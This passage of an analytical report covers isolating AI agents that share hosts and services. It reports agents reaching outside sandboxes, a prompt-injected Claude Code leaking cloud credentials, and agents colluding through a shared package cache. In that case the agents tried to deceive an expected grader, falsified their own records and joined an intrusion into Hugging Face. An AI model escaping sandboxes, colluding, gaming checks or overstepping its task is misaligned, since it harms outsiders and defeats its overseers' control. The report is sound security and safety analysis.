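Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to evaluate commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary without exceptions. In the first version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and left only the code the agent runs in the virtual machine, which it considers a minimal loss of security. It also moved out local tool servers, programs that give the agent extra tools, partly because some need to work with other software on the computer. The virtual machine does not confine those tools, and Anthropic treats them like any other software that a user or administrator decides to install.

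### Reach beyond the container

Operators may reason that the agents on a server are isolated because each has its own container. This follows only if three premises hold:

1. The container limits everything the agent can reach.
2. The boundary holds against a capable agent.
3. Nothing inside the container carries another principal's authority.

A container does not normally limit everything. To see why, divide *E*, the set of resource-action pairs that an agent can exercise, into pairs on the host machine and pairs that outside services accept. Leakage is then

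*L* = (*E*<sub>host</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>service</sub>) − *G*.

A container shrinks *E*<sub>host</sub>. Even if it leaves nothing in *E*<sub>host</sub> outside *G*, the agent's leakage is still *E*<sub>service</sub> − *G*. An operator could remove this leakage by cutting the agent off from the services, but most agents need some of them to work. For example, AgentCore's default roles gave agents access to each other's memories through the cloud account, regardless of which machines they ran on. Containers on one host may also be able to reach each other over the network.

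An agent can still leak data when its network access is limited to a few approved addresses. Cowork's virtual machine could contact Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to function. Outsiders showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but the network filter checked only the destination, which was on the approved list, so it allowed the upload.

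Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there. In terms of Lampson's matrix, one approved address had added many pairs to *E*, including uploads to strangers' accounts. Similarly, if Alice's and Bob's agents ran in separate virtual machines but could both contact one file-storage service, each would have access to every function of that service.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy, a program that inspects the traffic and passes only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's to the server. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to bypass the proxy. Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe the general risk in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, which draws on a year of running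 Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent with access to live cloud systems. They write that an agent may bypass any control inside an environment it can inspect or influence.

Operators sometimes give a contained agent internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A stronger container would not have prevented this while the connection was open. Enabling internet access was AISI's normal practice for such tests at the time, but AISI has since ended it.

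### Strength against a capable agent

An agent gets through a boundary only if there is a flaw, the agent tries to use it and the attempt succeeds:

P(escape) = P(flaw) × P(attempt | flaw) × P(success | flaw, attempt).

"Flaw" here includes configuration mistakes as well as software bugs. Two recent evaluations used deliberately planted weaknesses, so they provide evidence about the second and third factors but not the first.

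SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI, measures how well models can escape from containers. Each of its 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a known weakness and asks it to escape and read a file on the host, without telling it what the weakness is. Four tasks involve the software that coordinates groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs containers, and six involve the kernel. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

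In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, escaped in only 27%. This may be partly because it was less willing to keep trying, rather than less skilled, since it stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs. Repeated attempts are cheap, as many runs cost only about a dollar.

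The large models did best on common configuration mistakes that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded on 40% of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks. No model solved the hardest tasks, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. It reports that every successful escape used an already public weakness.

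These results went out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. It could process 40 times as much text as the original tests allowed, which accounts for some of the improvement. But with the same higher limit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 31 runs and Mythos Preview failed in 14.

In all 14 of those failures the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's own attempt had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it attracts attention and ends the agent's run. But some attempts crashed the whole machine running the container, and on a shared server that would stop Bob's agent as well as Alice's.

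The benchmark overstates the danger to a well-run server, because the team planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape and did little monitoring. It does not test escapes through a hypervisor, so it is not evidence that virtual machines fail. However, the models also found four ways out that the designers had not intended, some of them through default login credentials left in place, even though the designers were specialists building a sandbox to test escapes.

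*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether a model tries to leave a sandbox when nobody asks it to. Siren gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something that would help to finish it, such as a file or a credential, outside. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), the tests used more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 weakened sandboxes, including Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines. The tasks might urge the model to hurry or to search for something, but they never told it to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to.

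Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 family, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. But their rate of unjustified use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Earlier in November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported higher figures, 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, for the use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. These figures probably count all use of outside material, justified or not. On either measure, the rate fell by more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

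The much smaller fall in reaching outside the sandbox matters more for agents that share a machine than Anthropic's emphasis on misuse suggests. If Alice's agent opens a file outside its sandbox that belongs to Bob, it breaches Bob's confidentiality even if it never uses the contents.

When the system prompt described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check of each command, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. As 杨 reports, Anthropic warns that none of these rates is a probability for real use, and that the measures don't replace a correctly configured sandbox. Pogorelec adds that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which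 makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Broken walls or open doors?

Neither evaluation shows how often real sandboxes have a flaw that an agent could use. Across the three products, Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors dependable, but the network filter it had written itself failed. This is probably because skilled attackers have been testing the established tools for years, while hardly anyone outside a company examines its custom code.

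Other incidents also suggest that configuration is the usual problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as serious. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos Preview, records that the model, which had solved all 18 of AISI's tasks with planted weaknesses, found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software in outside testing.

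There are exceptions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Correct settings and timely updates don't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic also disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, though it rated the incident low in severity.

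On balance, an operator who uses a patched virtual machine should worry more about what is connected to it than about the hypervisor. There is less reason to trust plain containers. A survey cited by Marchand and colleagues lists more than 200 weaknesses in container software and the layers around it, and models can now exploit many such weaknesses when a system has them. A container that shares its kernel with another principal's agent therefore needs prompt updates for as long as it runs.

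Configuration failures still matter to Bob because he depends on the sandbox as the operator has set it up. If agents are good at finding the mistakes that busy people make, a boundary that is sound in principle may still fail often.

### Other people's authority inside the container

Even an unbroken container can give its agent power over other agents. For example, an operator may share a host folder with the container or give the agent access to Docker's controls. Anyone who can control Docker on a machine can usually control every container it runs, so the agent then has the operator's authority over the other containers. SandboxEscapeBench includes both mistakes among its easier tasks and counts exploiting them as an escape, although the agent is mostly using access that someone gave it.

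Credentials are the most common case. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like ordinary work instructions. The prompt led Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude did this 24 times.

The model had little reason to be suspicious, since the request came from its own user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the outgoing connection. The figure comes from one well-made prompt, so it doesn't show how often Claude leaks credentials in general. If the file had held a key that Bob also relied on, tricking someone else's agent would have harmed Bob.

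Staff then discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, until somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. The shared chat could have carried the instructions to all of these agents, however well their containers worked.

The approved-address case involved the opposite mistake, in which a credential brought in by the attacker gave Claude somewhere to put the user's files. To keep principals apart, an operator must therefore control which keys enter a container as well as which might leave it. Anthropic's fix does this by rejecting any key other than the one it issued.

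An agent can also gain authority through a shared project folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a design fault in Claude Code, which acted on content from a project folder, in the most direct case the project's settings, before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed the fault by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement. But if Alice's and Bob's containers both include the same project folder, Bob may agree to trust the project without knowing that Alice's agent has edited its settings.

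Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine only a limited token for the session. This satisfies the third premise for those credentials. Users also tend to forget about keys they leave in their own workspace, and this arrangement can't satisfy the premise for those keys.

### Costs in speed, usefulness and visibility

Stronger isolation takes longer to start and uses more memory, because each virtual machine needs its own kernel. Anthropic's comparison lists a full start-up of the virtual machine as Cowork's overhead but describes Claude Code's local sandbox as low-latency. The delay matters little to someone who opens Cowork once in a morning, but more to an operator who starts a fresh environment for each of thousands of short tasks. That operator may be tempted to reuse one environment for several principals, which would bring back the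 sharing that the virtual machine was meant to prevent.

Isolation also takes away things that agents need. An agent without network access can't install software or look up documentation, and one that can read a folder but not write to it can't fix the code there. One compromise, which Cowork offers, is to let a user connect a folder whose files the agent can read and change but not delete. Asking a person to approve each exception makes more work for that person. Mehta and Agarwal observe that if every meaningful action needs approval, a human is still operating the system one click at a time.

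Automatic approval takes less work but is less reliable. The check that Claude Code can run on each command wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic presents the check as an extra layer inside a sandbox rather than a replacement for one.

A virtual machine can also hide an agent's activity from the security software that many companies use to monitor programs on employees' computers. When these companies' security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that the software detected the virtual machine only as a single opaque program. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If Alice's agent misuses a shared service from inside such a machine, the operator may learn of it only from the service's records. If the agents share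 a key, those records won't show which agent was responsible.

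## Giving each agent its own identity and permissions

If Alice's and Bob's agents share a memory store, the store must control what each agent can do there, however good their sandboxes are. It must first identify which agent is calling (authentication) and then check what that agent is allowed to do (authorisation). If the store gives both agents the same key, it cannot identify which one is calling, so no authorisation rule can separate them.

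### Accounts and expiring tokens

The most direct remedy is to give each agent a separate account at each service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, recommends building each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key missing from it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. This comparison can reveal agents nobody registered and accounts whose agents no longer exist.

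Each account needs a credential, often a fixed key that works until somebody cancels it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that such keys prove nothing about who is using them and usually give access to everything the service offers. People also leave copies in settings files and logs.

A short-lived token for a single task is safer. The agent first proves its identity to an authorisation server, which returns a signed token that specifies the service, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The service checks the signature and refuses any request outside those terms. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password, already provides much of this.

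Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. A token stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half of that life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and five minutes for a ten-minute token. Five minutes is still long enough for an agent to delete a database, so which actions the token permits matters at least as much. Expiry also achieves little if the agent can get a new token whenever it asks.

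Most tokens work for anyone who presents them. With a newer method called proof of possession, the agent must also sign its requests with a private key, which makes a copied token useless on its own. This protects Bob only if Alice's agent can't read his agent's private key, so giving the agents separate identities at a service depends on keeping them separate on the machine.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

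A credential proxy is a program outside the agent's sandbox that holds a secret, such as a password, so the agent never has it and can't leak it. The agent sends the proxy a request without the secret. The proxy checks the request, adds the secret, calls the service and returns the answer.

The agent can still misuse its access by asking the proxy to make a harmful call. The proxy can also become a confused deputy. If one proxy holds both Alice's and Bob's deployment tokens and chooses between them based on the website named in the request, Alice's agent could deploy Bob's website by naming it. To prevent this, the proxy must verify which agent is calling and choose the token based on that agent's identity. The proxy should also limit which functions it will call, which Cowork's original network filter did not do.

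### Access lists and capabilities

A service can record permissions as access-control lists or as capabilities. An access-control list belongs to a resource and specifies who may use it and how, like a column of Lampson's matrix. When a request arrives, the service checks the caller's identity against the list. A capability belongs to its holder and specifies a resource and a right, such as "Alice's notes, read", so an agent's capabilities together correspond to a row of the matrix. In this case, the service checks whether the capability covers the request.

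An access list makes it easy to see who can read Bob's notes and to remove someone's access, but it works badly for delegation. If Alice asks Bob's agent to tidy a folder and names one of Bob's private folders, the check succeeds because the agent has Bob's permissions. The Tymshare compiler failed in the same way. Capabilities prevent this because Alice has no ticket for Bob's folder to give the agent.

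Tickets are harder to keep track of. If Bob's agent passes a ticket to three helpers, the folder's owner may not know who has it. Language models make this worse because a ticket in an agent's context is ordinary text that can end up in a transcript or another agent's notes. The runtime should therefore hold the ticket and show the model only a label for it.

Systems often combine access lists with capabilities. A list determines whether the authorisation server issues a token, and the token then works much like a capability until it expires.

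### Labels that follow information

Access control lists and capabilities control who can open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Information-flow control labels the data itself, and anything a program derives from that data inherits the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent developed at Microsoft that applies this idea.

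One kind of label is the set of people allowed to read something. When an agent combines two texts *x* and *y*, the result gets the label

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Alice and Bob may both read one note but only Bob may read another, only Bob may read a summary of the two. Ordinary software outside the model then blocks any message addressed to anyone who isn't allowed to read its contents. This would also have protected the researcher whose unpublished research direction leaked through a group's "playbook", if the original notes had been labeled correctly.

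A second label records whether data comes from a trusted source. Fides blocks consequential actions, such as a bank transfer, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them. Reading one untrusted email would otherwise taint everything the agent did afterwards, so Fides stores such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second, isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request.

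Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some with hostile instructions planted in the data. An ordinary agent without policies carried out 152 of the planted instructions. With policies on, neither the ordinary agent nor Fides carried out any. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed without an attack, using GPT-4o.

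| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | Fides, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Compared with the unprotected agent, the average across the four groups drops from 84% to 50%. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and the newer o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably lose less.

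A better model can't recover all of the loss, because some of the failures are intended. Many banking tasks involve following the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. The team also labelled a field as untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator with better information about sources could be less strict.

The tests are weaker evidence about leakage between principals, since every attack was hostile text aimed at one user's agent. Fides also treats its replies to the user as harmless by default and checks labels only before tool calls. That is reasonable for an agent with one user, but an agent that serves both Alice and Bob would also need to check labels before replying, because it could read Bob's note and repeat it to Alice. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent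 calls or how long it takes.

### Rules about paths between agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent decides. Its system, SEAgent, labels every tool, agent and database with attributes such as trustworthiness and sensitivity, and records which of them passed information to which. Before each tool call, SEAgent searches this record for any path the rules forbid.

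In one demonstration, an unverified search agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent had permission to open it, so a check on that agent alone would have allowed the call. SEAgent blocked the call because the path started at an unverified agent and ended at a sensitive tool. This directly remedies the confused deputy problem, but Ji and colleagues tested it only in this case because they lacked a large benchmark.

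The tests with hostile text were more thorough. On AgentDojo, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39% of the time, and none succeeded against SEAgent. A second benchmark planted hostile text in a database that the agent consulted. The unprotected agent obeyed it in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and SEAgent again blocked every attack.

On API-Bank, a test of whether agents make the right tool calls, SEAgent averaged 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this "a modest difference", but on tasks with two tools the score fell from 74% to 50%. SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or with three or more. In a version of the test without SEAgent's memory component, the two-tool score fell only from 79% to 71%, so that component may have caused much of the loss. The rules blocked only two harmless tasks,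 both because the system treated Wikipedia as an untrusted source.

SEAgent is limited in what it can do for agents that share a machine or account. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile text prompts them to, but much of the leakage described so far needed no attacker. SEAgent's labels mark data as personal or general but don't record whose it is. It keeps users apart by giving each a separate history, a design the team supported with argument rather than experiment. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

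### Permissions inside a shared memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a private store. It calls access-control lists for notes "a natural but unexplored solution". "Unexplored" is too strong, because *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed an approach between full sharing and full isolation.

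Their design gives each user private notes and also keeps a shared collection. Each note carries a permanent record of when it was written, which user and agents contributed, and which resources they consulted. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it may draw on the notes

*M*(*u*, *a*, *t*) = {*m* : *A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*)}.

Here *A*(*m*) is the set of agents that contributed to note *m*, and *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents that user *u* may currently use. *R*(*m*) is the set of resources behind the note, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources that agent *a* may currently use. Suppose Alice and Bob can both use a coding agent, but only Bob can use a billing agent. Alice can benefit from shared notes that the coding agent wrote for Bob, but not from any that the billing agent helped to write. Because the rule uses current permissions, nobody has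 to relabel old notes when Alice's access changes.

The rule doesn't stop Alice from reading a note of what Bob told the coding agent if the agent consulted no resource. In that case *R*(*m*) is empty, and the second condition holds because the empty set is a subset of every set. The first holds because Alice can use the coding agent too. What Bob said is protected only if the note was earlier filed as private rather than shared. *AIM* (2026), a later system, automates that decision and enforces access in the index that searches use, but a note it wrongly classified as shared would still be open to others.

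Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the permission filter in their system, *MAP-Graph*, by removing it. The system gives a note derived from several others the intersection of their permissions, much as Fides does. Across 2,700 invented tasks in office work, software and research, removing the filter made the agents more useful but allowed every unauthorised read that the team observed. The system's overall scores for usefulness and leakage did not reveal this failure, so an operator needs to count unauthorised reads separately. By default, MAP-Graph also lets every agent on a task read a new note whose sources carry no permissions.

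A system that controls who can access memory must also handle requests to delete it. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents on 91 long episodes involving several people, with 2,218 checks of whether they gave useful answers, withheld restricted information and stopped using deleted information. It found a consistent tension between these three goals. *Who Remembers What?* found little leakage in its probes, but warns that this does not justify a shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

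In the Alice and Bob example, with separate containers and one shared store, each agent could exercise 8 pairs of resource and action but had permission for only 6. If each agent has its own credential and the store lets it read and write only its own principal's notes, *E* falls to 6 and leakage to 0. The same change would not help two agents under one account, because each could read the store credential in the other's files, and leakage would stay at 6.

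Zero covers only the six resources in the table. It leaves out network connections between the containers, side channels such as response times, and misuse of granted access, such as a misleading note in a folder that Bob agreed to share.

### The agent's own identity or its user's

Many products let an agent act as its user, with the user's accounts and permissions, instead of giving the agent its own identity.

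There is a good case for letting an agent use Bob's account. The agent works immediately, with nothing to register. Bob's employer has already decided what Bob may see, and the agent's access changes when he changes jobs and ends when he leaves. Bob remains responsible for what the agent does in his name. He also can't use the agent to reach anything he couldn't reach himself.

An agent with its own broad permissions lacks that last protection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can approve payments that an ordinary user could not, and the logs look legitimate because they show the trusted agent's identity. Giving an agent a separate identity can therefore create a confused deputy, although it can also help to trace one.

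The strongest argument for separate identities is accountability. When an agent uses its user's credentials, logs record its actions as the user's. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that someone can't later deny an action, which matters in finance and health care. Separate identities also let an administrator revoke a misbehaving agent's access without locking its user out of their own accounts.

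Inherited access is convenient partly because it is broad. Bob's permissions suit a person who opens a few files a day and knows which to leave alone. An agent works much faster and may try several ways to reach a goal, including using credentials that somebody left behind.

Letting an agent act as the user is still easier than giving it its own identity, especially outside companies. An online shop doesn't control its customers' agents, and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer has given the agent a password. NIST accepts that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Work on giving consumers' agents credentials tied to their users is at an early stage.

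Anthropic suggests that the answer may be "a blend of the two". Revoking Cowork's limited session token, for example, leaves the user's own access intact. A more general blend would give the agent its own identity but limit each request to what both the agent and the requester may do:

allowed(*a*, *u*) = permissions(*a*) ∩ permissions(*u*).

Suppose Alice and Bob share one assistant that has access to all 12 pairs in the earlier example. When it works for Alice, the intersection leaves only her 6, and when it works for Bob, only his. The log can record both the assistant and the requester. Using the intersection keeps the main advantage of inherited access, that nobody gains extra permissions through the agent, and still lets an administrator restrict or remove the agent separately from its users.

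The blend depends on knowing who is asking. An agent that accepts a copied display name as proof of identity would apply the wrong person's permissions. It is also unclear whose permissions should apply when an agent works overnight for a whole team, or when a scheduled task continues after the person who set it up has left. Limiting the agent to the permissions that all team members share might leave it unable to work, while giving it every permission that any member has would bring leakage back.

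### Official guidance

Governments mostly favour separate identities tied to a responsible person or organisation. In May 2026, agencies including Australia's cyber security centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends separate keys and a registry, and says agents should not be able to change their own privileges. It also says that any permission one agent passes to another should expire and leave a record, that services should check permissions at each use instead of only at start-up, and that logs should be out of agents' reach. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though many companies already use them for riskier or more sensitive work.

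NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on topics such as the standards that organisations already use and how to trace agents' actions. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project.

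By November, NIST had posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".) The page still described the project as a potential one whose scope NIST was working out, so companies that want to follow a finished NIST guideline on agent identity will have to wait.

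A registry is simplest when one organisation runs all the agents. If Alice and Bob work for different companies, each company needs a reason to trust the identities the other issues and a way to learn when the other revokes one. Reid and colleagues say that controls between organisations depend on infrastructure that is missing, including agent identity standards.

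## Agents meant to be isolated that found a way to communicate

Separate identities and permissions protect the services that an operator knows its agents share. Agents may also share something that nobody thought of as a way to communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages through the server that supplied them with software.

### Unintended, covert and side channels

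An unintended channel is a path that agents can use to pass information, though the designer of their environment did not provide it for that purpose. The agents do not have to hide their use of it. A store of downloaded software becomes an unintended channel once agents leave notes there, even if the notes are in plain English and any employee could read them.

The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which is about how to stop a program from leaking its user's data to the program's owner. Lampson reserves the term for paths that nobody intended to transfer information, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. He lists storage that one program can write and another can read as a separate kind of leak, so a note in a shared folder is not a covert channel in his sense. Later usage often includes storage.

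A side channel, such as the response times discussed earlier, reveals information that no one deliberately sent. The July case began similarly, when agents noticed traces of each other's downloads. The traces became a communication channel when the agents started leaving them on purpose.

### A message board made of folder names

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into test software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of text, the "flag", as proof. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6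 Sol.

Each agent had its own sandbox, but all of them installed software from the same package repository, Artifactory, which keeps copies of what its clients download in a cache. This repository did not separate its users' activity, so agents that looked through the cache found signs of others at work. One agent found that the permissions it needed to install packages also let it create folders, and that a folder's name could carry a message. Late on 8 July, it used a folder name to ask for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible.

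Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents could do this without any sandbox failing. OpenAI had given them permission to install software, which also let them leave text for one another. In the notation used earlier, that ability was in *E* but not in *G*. The design fault was to connect agents that should have been separate to one repository that all of them could read and write, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism.

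Blocking uploads might not have stopped the agents from communicating. Some of them had started another, less popular board on the same server about five hours earlier by requesting pages with invented names, which the repository kept where others could see them. Agents can communicate through any cache that shows one client's requests to another, even if they can't upload anything to it. Giving each agent its own cache should prevent both methods.

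The July board replaced an earlier one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the repository since May. In the first note, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing data file. These agents built the earlier board using a login that OpenAI had issued to all of them, without exploiting any vulnerability. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and stopped giving new runs the shared login. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

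One team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found an evaluation using the repository as an improvised message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know how significant the board was. They addressed a break-in and an overloaded server and cleared the messages, but agents still had other ways to write new ones.

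### Why the agents joined in

Agents with unsolvable tasks had the most reason to explore their surroundings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because stuck agents also keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

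Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that gave the correct answer to any task. They hesitated to use it because the benchmark's paper had led them to expect a grader that would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version had no such check, and METR believes the shortcut alone would have earned a perfect score. The agents didn't know this and spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected. Some found ways to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found small tests of this in at least 96 transcripts.

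About 700 agents also joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained access to some of its internal systems and private data. METR had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure. Twenty-five had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels closely.

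Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. They often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent recognised this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. The sender had no authority over Hugging Face and no more authority over the task than the first agent. Unlike in the delegation experiments described earlier, no runtime had wrongly labelled the message as coming from the user.

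### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents coordinated most of the intrusion and divided participants into what they called lanes.

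Some of the work helped the group but hurt the agent doing it. For example, evidence about the grader could appear only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Coordinators therefore recruited agents with little remaining budget to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. One recruiter urged a reluctant agent to keep its promise because the result "saves hundreds". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, objected that it would lose its own chance, but eventually wrote "Sacrifice rational." METR noticed no agents that used the board while leaving the general work to others, and it saw few explicit trades.

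Hundreds of agents used the same files and accounts and often got in each other's way, so they developed a small set of rules. A shared item could have an *owner*, who was responsible for changing it. Agents used *HOLD* to ask everyone else to leave something alone and *VETO* to object to a proposed action. Nothing enforced these rules, so they worked only when other agents respected them.

The agents' rules sometimes worked. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner should write the file. The teammate looked at how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and told the others that it had paused its own writes and was monitoring. In other cases the rules helped little.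 One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and then went ahead, and another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

The rules mainly protected the agents from one another and did less to protect outsiders. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that there was no HOLD on them and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It treated its peers' lack of objection as permission from the credentials' owner. In at least one case, the rules did protect an outsider. An agent with access to somebody's email credentials asked on the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped it.

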